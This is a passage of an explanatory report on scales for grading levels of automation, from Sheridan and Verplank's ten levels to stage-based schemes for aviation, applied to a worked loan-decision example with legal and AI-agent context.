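# Levels of automation: grading how much an algorithm contributes to a decision

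## What is being graded when a decision is called automated?

A level of automation describes how much of a task or decision software performs. The scale runs from a person doing all the work to software doing all of it with no person involved. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version, which has ten levels, in 1978. Since then, car engineers, lawyers and developers of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) have made their own scales, with fewer levels and different wording.

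In everyday speech, people call a loan decision "automated" both when a computer turns down applicants overnight and when a loan officer glances at a credit score before deciding. A grading scheme is supposed to assign these two cases different levels.

### Three ways to decide on a loan

Suppose a bank buys software that scores how likely an applicant is to repay, based on income, debts and payment history. The bank can build at least three procedures around that score.

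In the advisory arrangement, a loan officer reads the score along with the applicant's payslips, bank statements and letter, then decides. The bank's rules don't require the officer to follow the score or to explain a decision that goes against it.

In the confirmation arrangement, the software turns the score into a recommendation to approve or refuse. The officer must either confirm the recommendation or override it by making a different decision. Confirming takes one click, while overriding requires a written reason.

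In the cut-off arrangement, the bank sets a minimum score and the software refuses everyone below it without an officer opening the file. The officer sees only the remaining applicants and decides among them. Crowston and Bolici (2019), in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, describe the general mechanism, in which a machine learning system scores how well a case matches a pattern and a comparison with a threshold converts the score into a decision. Somebody at the bank chose the threshold, so human judgement went into the policy but not into the individual refusals.

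The program and the data can be identical in all three arrangements.

### Why anyone assigns a grade

Engineers began grading automation out of concern for safety. Crowston and Bolici cite the many studies of pilots using autopilots that identified a problem called automation surprise, in which the operator loses track of what the system is doing and then either meets an unexpected action or struggles to take over in a crisis. Once designers know which parts of a job the software performs, they can work out what the person still needs to see. Crowston and Bolici think the problem is particularly awkward for machine learning, because often nobody can pinpoint the reason for a given output. The loan officer in the cut-off arrangement faces the same problem. If a fault in the data led the software to refuse everyone paid weekly, the officer would notice only that fewer such people were turning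 up.

Lawyers need to grade automation because legal duties depend on the grade. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits certain automated decisions in principle, with exceptions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) splits the rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on data processing, the processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for the person. One of the paper's examples is a bank that automatically denies credit. However, much software only supplements human judgement, and according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) such systems "appear to escape the prohibition". On that reading, a bank could avoid the prohibition without changing its software, by having an officer look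 at every file.

British law now defines a solely automated decision by the person's contribution, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), most automated consumer credit predictions are lawful by default, but the lender has to inform the applicant, let the applicant make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. If an officer played a meaningful part in the decision, the applicant cannot claim these safeguards.

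Another reason to grade automation is to track how many important decisions people still make. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start from the worry that if people make too few of these decisions, they may lose the skills and institutions they would need to take them back. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this process. They distinguish between organisations removing people from decision-making roles, organisations giving AI systems decision-making power, and AI systems shaping which alternatives reach the people who decide. The last of these happens on a small scale in the cut-off arrangement, where the software determines which applications the officer reads.

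The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content, and to file the explanation in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. According to the Commission's summary for one six-month period, 367 active platforms filed about 3.8 billion explanations, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. These figures are a poor measure of consequential decisions, because demoting a single post and closing a business account each count as one decision.

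The purpose of a definition affects where people draw the boundary of automation. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) offers lawmakers two nested definitions for government use. The broad one, meant for inventories and commissions of inquiry, lists 25 functions, from predicting and scoring to mapping and merging. The narrow one, meant for laws that ban systems or impose audits, lists five. Both cover software that either aids or replaces a decision. If the lender were a public agency, all three loan arrangements would fall under both definitions, while a strict reading of Article 22 covers only the refusals below the cut-off.

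### What the grade attaches to

A grade can describe a product, a deployment of it, a single case, or one step within a case. Much confusion comes from applying a grade for one of these to another.

Product grades usually describe what software can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, distinguishes this from what an organisation lets the software do. Under the framework, an assessment of capability informs the permitted level of autonomy but does not determine it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar view. It sketches one agent, with fixed capability, handling the same request at five levels of autonomy. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role has to change between levels.

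So two offices can buy the same product and deserve different grades. If one branch of the bank runs the scoring software in the advisory arrangement and another runs it in the cut-off arrangement, the vendor's brochure may be accurate for both, but it won't be enough to determine either branch's grade. The grade of a commercial AI agent can also depend on how it is used. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and graded their autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. A single chat product could be at L1 in ordinary conversation and between L3 and L5 in its "deep research" mode. HubSpot Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, ranged from L1 to L3 while a customer was designing an agent and reached L5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers. Breeze requires human approval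 of actions by default, but the customer can change that setting, and agents that start on a trigger can run in the background without approval.

The same settings can lead to different practice because people change how they use a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it, but in a way that counting only approvals would not measure.

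A grade can also apply to a single case rather than a whole deployment. In the cut-off arrangement, software alone decides on applicants under the line and an officer decides on those over it, so one grade for the whole arrangement would describe neither kind of case well. The European Commission's content database avoids this problem by attaching a grade to each case. Under its technical filing instructions, *API and Schema*, a platform must mark every decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

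The same form has a separate yes-or-no field for whether the platform detected the content automatically, which is a grade for one step. In this report, a stage is one such step: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, or carrying out the choice. Crowston and Bolici divide tasks in much the same way and ask whether software can perform each stage. A stage profile is a set of grades, one per stage. The advisory arrangement would have an uneven profile, because software does much of the analysis and the officer does all of the choosing.

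### Formal authority and actual influence

Formal authority is the right, by rule or design, to settle the outcome. Actual influence is how much outcomes would change if the software's output were absent or different. Economists drew a closely related distinction for human organisations well before anyone applied it to software. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and attributes the gap between them to who holds the information.

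In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may always overrule the proposal. The superior learns about the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed superior who faces an informed subordinate approves the proposal, since she would risk choosing something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the superior is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, although the superior signs off on all of them. Overload and urgency lower *E* and so raise this share.

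The part of the model about information applies to software, but the part about conflicting interests fits less neatly because software has no career to advance. In the confirmation arrangement, an officer with sixty files to clear in an afternoon keeps formal authority over every file but may have little information with which to question any of the recommendations.

But a high rate of agreement does not prove that the software influenced the decisions. Suppose two officers have identical records, each confirming 98 out of 100 recommendations. One studies every file first and would have reached the same 98 decisions without the software, while the other clicks without reading. Conversely, if the bank sets its cut-off so low that any officer would have refused everyone beneath it, the software has formal authority over those refusals but almost no influence on who gets a loan.

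### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent coders give the same case the same grade. Validity is the extent to which the grade measures what it is meant to measure, here the software's part in the decision. Coders can agree on a grade that measures the software's part poorly.

The agent index offers some evidence of how consistently annotators grade. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, 1,350 in all, and had at least one other annotator review every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 fields, under 3%, and resolved them by discussion. This suggests that the annotators read their material in much the same way, although reviewing an entry is an easier test than coding it independently, and most of the fields had nothing to do with autonomy. The annotators relied on public information and ran no experiments on how the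 agents behaved, so if a developer's documentation was wrong about how much a user could intervene, careful annotators would have agreed on the wrong grade.

The content moderation filings better illustrate the question of validity. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the entries in the Commission's database with the periodic reports that the same platforms publish. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of automated moderation in their periodic reports, yet classified none of their individual decisions as fully automated. Any two people reading the database field would record the same grade for those decisions, so reliability would be perfect, but the field alone can't show whether the grade is right. A person may have played some part in every case, which would make "partially automated" accurate, or the companies may apply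 the label differently from TikTok, whose entries were predominantly fully automated.

### Levels as ranks

The numbers on these scales are ranks. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called such scales ordinal and gave the hardness of minerals as a classic example. The hardness scale puts minerals in order without specifying how much harder each is than the one before. Similarly, level 4 involves more automation than level 2, and level 8 more than level 6, but the two gaps need not be equal. One step up a scale may shorten a list of suggestions, while another may remove the person's last chance to stop the action.

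Comparing average levels can mislead because an ordinal scale fixes only the order of the levels. Suppose one office makes three kinds of decision at levels 2, 2 and 8, and another makes all three at level 3. The averages are 4 and 3, so the first office looks more automated. Relabelling level 3 as level 5 preserves the order, but the averages become 4 and 5, and the second office now looks more automated. The median, or middle value, is higher for the second office under both labellings. This is why Stevens accepted medians for ordinal scales and warned that means are in error to the extent that the intervals on the scale are unequal.

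He conceded that averaging often leads to fruitful results and did not want to outlaw it. Small differences between averages still call for some care. Anthropic, for instance, had its Claude model rate the autonomy of individual agent actions from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and automatic meeting reminders 7.6, a gap too small to mean much unless we know how far apart the underlying grades are. Counting the share of cases in one category, as the Commission does with its 43%, requires no assumption about the distances between grades.

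## What are Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels?

The ten levels come from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people could control undersea vehicles from a distance, particularly the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from somewhere else. The two engineers wrote the report at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under a US Navy contract.

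### Between manual and automatic control

Divers who went deeper risked their lives, so a remotely controlled vehicle was an attractive substitute. But steering one by hand was difficult. A submersible without a cable might send its operator only slow-scan video, a series of still pictures that arrive at intervals, and the vehicle keeps moving between pictures. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed laying a "predictor" display over the pictures. In simulations, operators with this aid kept good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible. Automatic control was not an alternative, because it could only follow simple preprogrammed routes or steer towards a target.

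*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank thought engineers lacked both the devices and the understanding to build a fully autonomous robot. They instead suggested supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it. They also suggested a set of levels of automation, which would let designers gain some of the benefits of autonomy without needing full autonomy.

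SUPERMAN, a system under development at the same laboratory, gives an idea of what they had in mind. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes it well. To teach it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical arm on the nut, recorded the position, and entered a short program by pressing buttons. The arm would grip the nut, turn it by 180 degrees and pull. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, which meant the nut was still on the bolt, the program went back and turned it again. Once the program was entered, the operator could run the whole routine with one button and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

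### The ten levels, step by step

The original table filled three pages, according to Johnson and colleagues. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes one choice rather than a whole job. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from six functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. One column listed what the person does and another what the computer does, and arrows between them showed which function leads to which.

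Suppose the single step is choosing how a mechanical arm should approach an instrument lost on the seabed. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) summarizes the levels for designers of large technical systems as follows.

At level 1 the operator works out the possible approaches and picks one without help. At level 2 the computer produces the options, perhaps one approach from above and two from the side, and the operator chooses among them. At level 3 the computer also recommends one of the options. At level 4 the computer selects a single approach, which the operator can accept or reject, and the operator still gives the order to move.

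At level 5 the computer moves the arm itself if the operator approves. At level 6 it moves the arm unless the operator vetoes the action within a given time. An operator who is busy with another screen therefore delays a level 5 system but not a level 6 system.

From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say before the arm moves, and the levels differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. A level 7 system always reports what it did, while a level 8 system reports only if the operator asks. At level 9 the computer decides what information to pass on, and at level 10 it also decides whether to pass on any.

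### The restatement of 2000

Most people who cite the ten levels use a later, shorter version, which they usually credit to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which also proposed grading four stages of a task separately. The wording is somewhat older than that paper. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) printed almost the same list in a 2003 design standard, and the FAA's *Automation* chapter credits it to a 1996 work by Sheridan and a 1998 report by the National Research Council.

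| Level | 1978 table, as summarised by The Aerospace Corporation | 2000 restatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person performs the whole task | The computer gives no help; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | The computer offers options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person chooses whether to perform it | The computer suggests one option |
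| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The computer acts if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in a given time | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person if asked | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked |
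| 9 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person, and whether to tell them anything | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

The biggest difference is at levels 3 and 4. The 1978 table had no level for narrowing a long list of options to a short one. The restatement added one at level 3 and merged the old levels 3 and 4 into a new level 4, at which the computer "suggests one alternative". In the older table, an operator who saw all the options and a recommendation was at level 3, and one who received a single selected action was at level 4. Both are at level 4 on the newer list, so readers can no longer tell from the number whether the operator could compare the suggestion with anything else. Two authors who write "level 3" may also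 be describing different systems.

The bottom of the scale changed too, although later accounts disagree about the original. In the Aerospace Corporation's account, the person performs the entire task at level 1. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, write that at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale a person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. Their reading suits the setting better, because an operator on a ship cannot reach the seabed and a machine always has to do the moving. On that reading, the SUPERMAN routine for removing a nut belongs near the bottom of the scale, since the operator chose the plan and the computer only carried it out. The restated list has no level for such a system. At its level 1 the person makes all the decisions and takes all the actions, and at every level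 where the computer acts, it has also selected the action. The list also has no level for a clerk who decides a case and leaves the software to send the letter and update the account.

The original wording of level 6 gave the operator more time. Johnson and colleagues reproduce the phrase "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", where the restatement has "a restricted time to veto". A two-second countdown would fit the restatement but hardly the original. The differences at levels 9 and 10 are harder to interpret, because the left-hand column of the table is a paraphrase and the 1978 text may not contain the same contrast.

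The shorter list also lost the column for the person's functions, the arrows, and a footnote which, according to Johnson and colleagues, said that other variations were possible. It mostly lists what the computer does. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". The FAA's standard, for example, turns a description of possible designs into a recommended limit on them. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 of the restated list.

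### Grading the three loan arrangements

If the loan officer takes a high credit score as a suggestion to approve, the advisory arrangement is roughly at level 3 of the 1978 table and level 4 of the restated list. The officer knows both options and may choose either. The fit isn't perfect, because a score is evidence about an applicant and neither list has a level for software that supplies evidence without proposing anything.

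The confirmation arrangement is at level 5 on both lists, because the software's choice takes effect once the officer confirms it. But the level does not reflect the bank's demand for a written reason for each override. The arrangement would stay at level 5 whether overriding took a single click or a meeting with the branch manager, though officers would probably override much less often if it took a meeting.

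The cut-off arrangement needs separate grades for applicants below and above the line. No officer approves the automatic refusals or can veto them, so they are at level 7 or above. The level depends on what the bank tells the officer afterwards. A daily list of refusals would make it level 7, and a log that the officer can search would make it level 8. If the software reported only the refusals it classed as unusual, it would be level 9, and if it reported nothing, level 10. A letter to the applicant doesn't affect the grade, because the scale considers what the operator is told, not what the person affected by the decision is told.

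Cases above the line are at level 1 if the officer doesn't see the score. If the officer does see it, they are at the same level as in the advisory arrangement. The same program is therefore near the top of the scale for some applicants and near the bottom for others.

These grades apply only if the decisive step is the decision on one application. If the bank can afford forty loans this month and the step is to pick the forty, software that removes the low scorers before the officer starts has narrowed the options, which is level 3 of the restated list. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The cars were fully autonomous at navigating a set course, but might be far from autonomous at going to the shop for groceries. They argue that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous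 if its task is defined narrowly enough. The title of the 1978 table tied the levels to a single step, which avoided part of this confusion, but researchers later applied them to whole systems and teams.

### Several variables in one order

Levels 1 to 4 differ in who produces the options and who chooses among them. At level 5, the computer carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6, the person can only veto the action, and at level 7 the person can no longer do even that. The levels above 7 differ only in whether the person is told what the computer did.

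These variables can be set independently. A designer could show the person all the options, a few or only one; require approval, allow a veto or do neither; and have the system report always, on request or at its own discretion. That makes 27 combinations for systems in which the computer acts. Some make little sense, but the scale includes only six. In Johnson and colleagues' main example, which is not on the scale, the computer acts unless someone stops it, as at level 6, but reports only when asked, as at level 8.

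The order works well enough when two systems differ in one variable. All else equal, a system that needs approval leaves more to the person than one that allows only a veto. But the order can mislead when systems differ in two variables. For example, software at one bank might decide every application alone, but always send the officer a full report with the alternatives it rejected, and let the officer reverse a refusal the next morning. Software at a second bank might ask the officer to approve each refusal, but not show that the applicant would have qualified for a smaller loan. The first bank is at level 7 and the second at level 5, so the second looks less automated. Yet the officer at the first bank can discover and correct a bad refusal, while the officer at the second may approve one without knowing that the bank could have offered a smaller loan.

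Johnson and colleagues raise the same difficulty in general terms. Whoever gathers the options can also filter them. If the person choosing has no other way to find out what was available, it is unclear whether gatherer or chooser has more power, even though gathering seems the lesser function. They conclude that the levels do not form a true order. That seems too strong for neighbouring levels such as 5 and 6, but it is fair when comparing a system that withholds options with one that withholds only the chance to object.

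*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a related criticism, calling the list one-dimensional because it can represent only cases where more automation means less human control. The paper proposes measuring automation and human control separately, so that a system can score high on both. SUPERMAN is a plausible early case because it repeated the turning and pulling without help, and the operator could still interrupt it by pulling on the stick.

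Researchers still use the restated list to classify systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to tools for exploring data through charts, where the user and the software can each take the initiative. The review found only five of the ten levels, the highest being the one where the system acts and then informs the user. In this field, the fine distinctions at the top of the scale about when the computer informs the user did not separate any of the tools. One tool, Voyager, designed charts completely. Its successor, Voyager 2, designed only part of each chart and let users edit the rest by hand, which the review counts as a lower level of automation. That is reasonable, but none of the ten descriptions mentions a computer that completes part of an answer and leaves the rest to the person.

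## Why were levels assigned separately to each stage of a decision?

The ten-level list has no clear place for software that only supplies a score, or for software that only carries out a clerk's decision. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues offered a way to grade such systems by giving each of the four stages of a task its own level.

### The four stages

Information acquisition is collecting the data, such as a loan applicant's credit record and payslips. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, such as how likely the applicant is to repay. Decision selection is choosing whether to approve or refuse the loan. Action implementation is carrying out that choice by sending the letter or paying out the loan. Parasuraman and colleagues let automation at each stage range from fully manual to fully automatic. They wrote for designers who had to choose what to automate and how far.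 They wanted designers to consider first how each choice would affect the people working with the system, then the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

The ten-level list had concentrated on the third stage. Luca Save, a specialist in air traffic control, explains in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) why that was too narrow. A remote control tower extends what a controller can see, while an aircraft's automatic brakes perform a task the pilot would otherwise do. These are different kinds of help, so it makes little sense to rank them on a single scale.

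"Low" and "high" therefore have to be defined separately for each stage. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues at the aircraft maker Airbus do this in some detail in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (2024). The framework keeps the four stages of the 2000 model and gives each one six levels, from 0 to 5.

For acquisition, level 0 means the operator looks at the world directly, perhaps through binoculars. At level 1 the system fetches and displays the information, and at level 2 it also filters or highlights items according to the operator's settings. From level 3 up, the system or its designers set the filtering criteria. The operator can see and change these criteria at level 3, can only see them at level 4, and can do neither at level 5.

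At level 0, a person does the analysis in their head or with pen and paper. A level 1 system makes simple calculations, such as comparing two figures, and a level 2 system classifies, interprets or makes complex predictions. Levels 3 to 5 again depend on whether the operator can change or see the criteria.

At level 0 of selection, the operator thinks up the options and picks one. At level 1 the system proposes or evaluates options, and at level 2 it preselects one for the operator to approve or replace. At level 3 the preselected option takes effect unless the operator vetoes it. At level 4 the system decides and informs the operator, and at level 5 it decides without informing anyone.

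At the implementation stage, the operator does everything by hand at level 0 and gets help with parts of the action at level 1. At level 2 the system carries out the whole sequence once the operator starts or approves it. At level 3 the system may start by itself, but the operator has to step in when prompted. At level 4 the operator can still watch and interrupt, but at level 5 the operator can no longer do either.

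Ruscio and colleagues intended each number to mean the same thing at every stage, but it only partly does. In acquisition and analysis, the upper levels measure control over the system's rules, while in selection and implementation they measure control over the individual case. A loan officer who cannot see how the software weighs income against debt is working with level 5 analysis, even if the bank lets the officer ignore the score.

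### Endsley and Kaber's ten allocations

The engineers Mica Endsley and David Kaber proposed another scheme slightly before the four-stage model. It also divided up the task but kept a single list of levels. They were worried about operators who fall "out of the loop", meaning that they stop controlling a process directly and lose track of it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the Pacific.

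Endsley and Kaber wanted levels at which the person and the computer both keep some of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) sets out their full scheme, which has four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to see what state the system is in, generating means formulating options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one, and implementing means carrying it out. The person, the computer or both together can perform each function.

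| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Change from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person | – |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both | Computer joins in monitoring and implementing |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer | Computer takes over implementing |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both | Computer joins in generating; person rejoins implementing |
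| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer | Computer takes over implementing |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | Computer joins in selecting |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer | Computer takes over generating; person takes back selecting |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer | Person rejoins generating; computer takes over selecting |
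| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer takes over generating |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer takes over monitoring |

The restated ten-level list had no level that matched the SUPERMAN routine. The routine fits batch processing, in which the person makes the plan and the computer carries it out.

Most steps up the list give the computer more of one function and take nothing away from it, but three steps add to one function and reduce another. Between levels 3 and 4, the computer gains a part in generating options and loses some of the implementing. Between levels 6 and 7, it takes over generating, but selecting goes back to the person. Between levels 7 and 8, the reverse happens. Level 7 raises Johnson and colleagues' question of whether the gatherer of options or the chooser has more power, so we cannot tell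 from the table whether it is more or less automated than level 6, where person and computer share both functions. The order holds for the other 42 of the 45 possible pairs of levels, because the higher level gives the computer at least as much of every function.

The list also includes only ten of the 81 combinations possible when each of four functions can be allocated in three ways. Monitoring is shared at eight of the ten levels, so it distinguishes only the two extremes. A credit score is hard to place because the list has no function for analysis. Computing the odds of repayment isn't quite scanning a display, nor is it formulating options.

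Even so, the four functions proved useful for describing a real cockpit. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a report to NASA by Mississippi State University and SA Technologies on work that Kaber led in 1999, graded the automatic flight modes of the MD-11 airliner. The team read the pilots' manual, consulted experienced pilots and drew up a hierarchy of everything the automatic systems could do. They sorted the flight control functions by stage, worked out which ones the pilots and the automation performed in each mode, and then looked for the matching level. Most modes had low levels of automation, and often they helped pilots only with implementing. To simulate the higher levels, the researchers had to imagine an expert system that could draw up flight plans, evaluate the pilots' own plans and pick the best.

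### Separate scales for air traffic control

Endsley and Kaber graded every function with the same three words. In 2012, Save and Feuerberg instead wrote a separate scale for each of the four stages proposed in 2000. They did so for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, whose automation guidelines needed finer distinctions than the existing schemes offered.

In the version that Save describes, acquisition and analysis each have five levels above the manual one, selection has six and implementation has eight. The selection scale runs from human decision making (C0) and decision making supported by artefacts (C1), through automated decision support (C2) and a "rigid" form of it (C3), to low-level, high-level and full automatic decision making (C4 to C6). The implementation scale distinguishes between help with single steps, help with a sequence of actions, and automation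 of the sequence. The team developed the scales from theory and from 26 examples of automation on aircraft and on the ground, so we would expect those examples to fit.

A collision avoidance system called TCAS shows the benefit of separate scales. When two aircraft come too close, TCAS tells the pilot which manoeuvre to make. Normally the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus developed a version in which an engaged autopilot flies it instead, and some people concluded that the pilot was no longer in the loop. On Save's scales, selection is graded C4 in both versions because TCAS picks the manoeuvre either way. Only implementation changes, rising from D2 to D6. It stays below the top level, D8, because the crew still monitors the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot. On the restated ten-level list, the system would probably move from level 4, where the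 computer suggests one option, to level 6 or 7. That would wrongly suggest that the software had more influence over the choice of manoeuvre, when only its role in flying it had grown.

Grading each stage separately also casts doubt on the common belief that aircraft are more automated than control towers. In Save's sample, most aircraft functions automated the implementation stage, while most of the controllers' tools automated acquisition or analysis. Pilots spend more of their time carrying out actions, and controllers spend more monitoring, planning and communicating. Aircraft seem more automated because replacing an action is more noticeable than replacing a calculation.

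The drawback is that grades from different stages are hard to compare. Level 5 is the top of the analysis scale but the middle of the implementation scale. Ruscio and colleagues gave every stage the same six levels, partly to avoid this problem. They also added a decision tree to help people assign levels, because in their experience even experts can find the levels of existing schemes hard to tell apart. Their scheme counts pen and paper as no support at all, whereas Save and Feuerberg have a separate level for such artefacts.

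Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen (2016), in *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years*, compared the published taxonomies and found that they differed in their levels and in how they defined them. The review set out these differences so that users could choose the taxonomy that suited their needs, and did not settle on one itself. Ruscio and colleagues, drawing on that review, attribute the variety to differences in method of categorising, degree of detail and field of use, and to advances in technology. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, found broad agreement about the two ends, fully manual and fully automated, but much less about what comes between them. One scheme has four levels, another ten, and some have more. This suggests that the number of levels reflects what a scheme's authors needed to distinguish rather than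 a fact about automation itself.

### Profiles of the three loan arrangements

The Airbus levels are general enough to apply to a bank. Suppose the officer can see but not change the list of records the software consulted, and the vendor keeps the scoring formula secret. In the advisory arrangement, the officer writes to the applicant and sets up the loan by hand. In the confirmation arrangement, one click also sends the letter. In the cut-off arrangement, refusals go out automatically and the officer receives a list of them the next day.

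| Arrangement | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 4 | 5 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut-off, below the line | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Applicants above the line get the same profile as in the advisory arrangement if the officer sees their scores. The grades describe only the software's tasks. An officer in the advisory arrangement who reads the applicant's letter and payslips is doing separate acquisition and analysis, at level 0.

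The first two columns are identical. In all three arrangements, the software does the analysis alone, by a method nobody at the branch can inspect. The advisory arrangement's position on the ten-level list, level 3 or 4, does not show this. If a fault in the formula marked down everyone paid weekly, it would distort the score in all three arrangements, but the chance of catching it would differ. An officer who reads payslips might notice that a reliable earner has a strangely low score, while an officer who sees only a recommendation probably would not.

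The profile also makes it easier to see what a proposed change would achieve. If the bank required an officer to approve every refusal below the line, selection would fall from 4 to 2 and analysis would stay at 5. If the bank instead obtained the formula from the vendor and showed it to its officers, analysis would fall to 4, but the refusals would still go out automatically.

Like the ten-level list, the profile doesn't show how much effort an override takes. It also doesn't show whether the software learns. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that this needs a separate scale, which they call technical autonomy. In their example, two programs could do the same share of a doctor's diagnostic work, but one follows a fixed procedure on a limited set of data while the other draws on outside networks and adapts to earlier diagnoses. Likewise, a scoring formula that the vendor last changed five years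 ago would have the same stage profile as one that updates itself every night, but the bank would have to check the self-updating formula much more often.

### Where the stages loop and overlap

The four stages suggest a sequence, but real decisions often return to an earlier stage. When an applicant's score is borderline, an officer may go back to acquisition by asking for another bank statement, then run the software again before deciding. If the software chooses which applicants may send more documents, that choice affects the outcome, but a single pass through the four stages has no place to record it. An analyst could record it by treating the request as a small decision with its own four stages, although the number of profiles then grows quickly.

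Experienced people may also skip stages. Ruscio and colleagues concede that the stages describe a textbook case and may not allow for an operator's experience, complacency or rules of thumb. Someone who recognises a familiar pattern and reacts at once may not analyse and select in separate steps. More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial processes in realistic simulators, prefer not to rely on models whose predictive value they consider questionable. These objections count more against the stages as a theory of how people think than as a list of jobs that a person or machine must do. The bank still needs a credit record, an assessment and a decision, even if an experienced officer deals with all three at once.

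The border between analysis and selection is harder to draw, because a good enough analysis can imply the choice. Suppose a loan earns the bank £200 if the applicant repays and loses it £1,800 if not. With a probability *p* of default, the expected profit in pounds is 200 × (1 − *p*) − 1,800 × *p*, or 200 − 2,000 × *p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 10%. If the software reports a 12% risk of default, the officer has a real choice only if they have other information, doubt the figure or have aims besides profit. Selection could be graded at level 0, because the software has not proposed a refusal, or at level 1 or 2, because the figure leads to the same result as a recommendation to refuse. The table therefore gives two grades for the advisory arrangement.

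The same difficulty arises with the arrival manager, a tool that calculates the order and times for aircraft to land. Ruscio and colleagues grade its calculations as analysis, at level 5, and its advice to controllers as selection, at level 2. Yet a message that an aircraft should lose two minutes is both the result of the calculation and an instruction. Save describes two configurations of such a tool and treats both as selection. One told controllers roughly how much time an aircraft should gain or lose, and the other gave an exact speed and the time to begin the descent. Controllers preferred the first in that setting because they could lose the time by slowing the aircraft or by starting its descent early. With the second, a controller who could not follow the instructions precisely had to ignore the tool. So a controller's freedom to choose depended on how exact the output was, whether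 one calls it analysis or selection.

### Turning four grades into one

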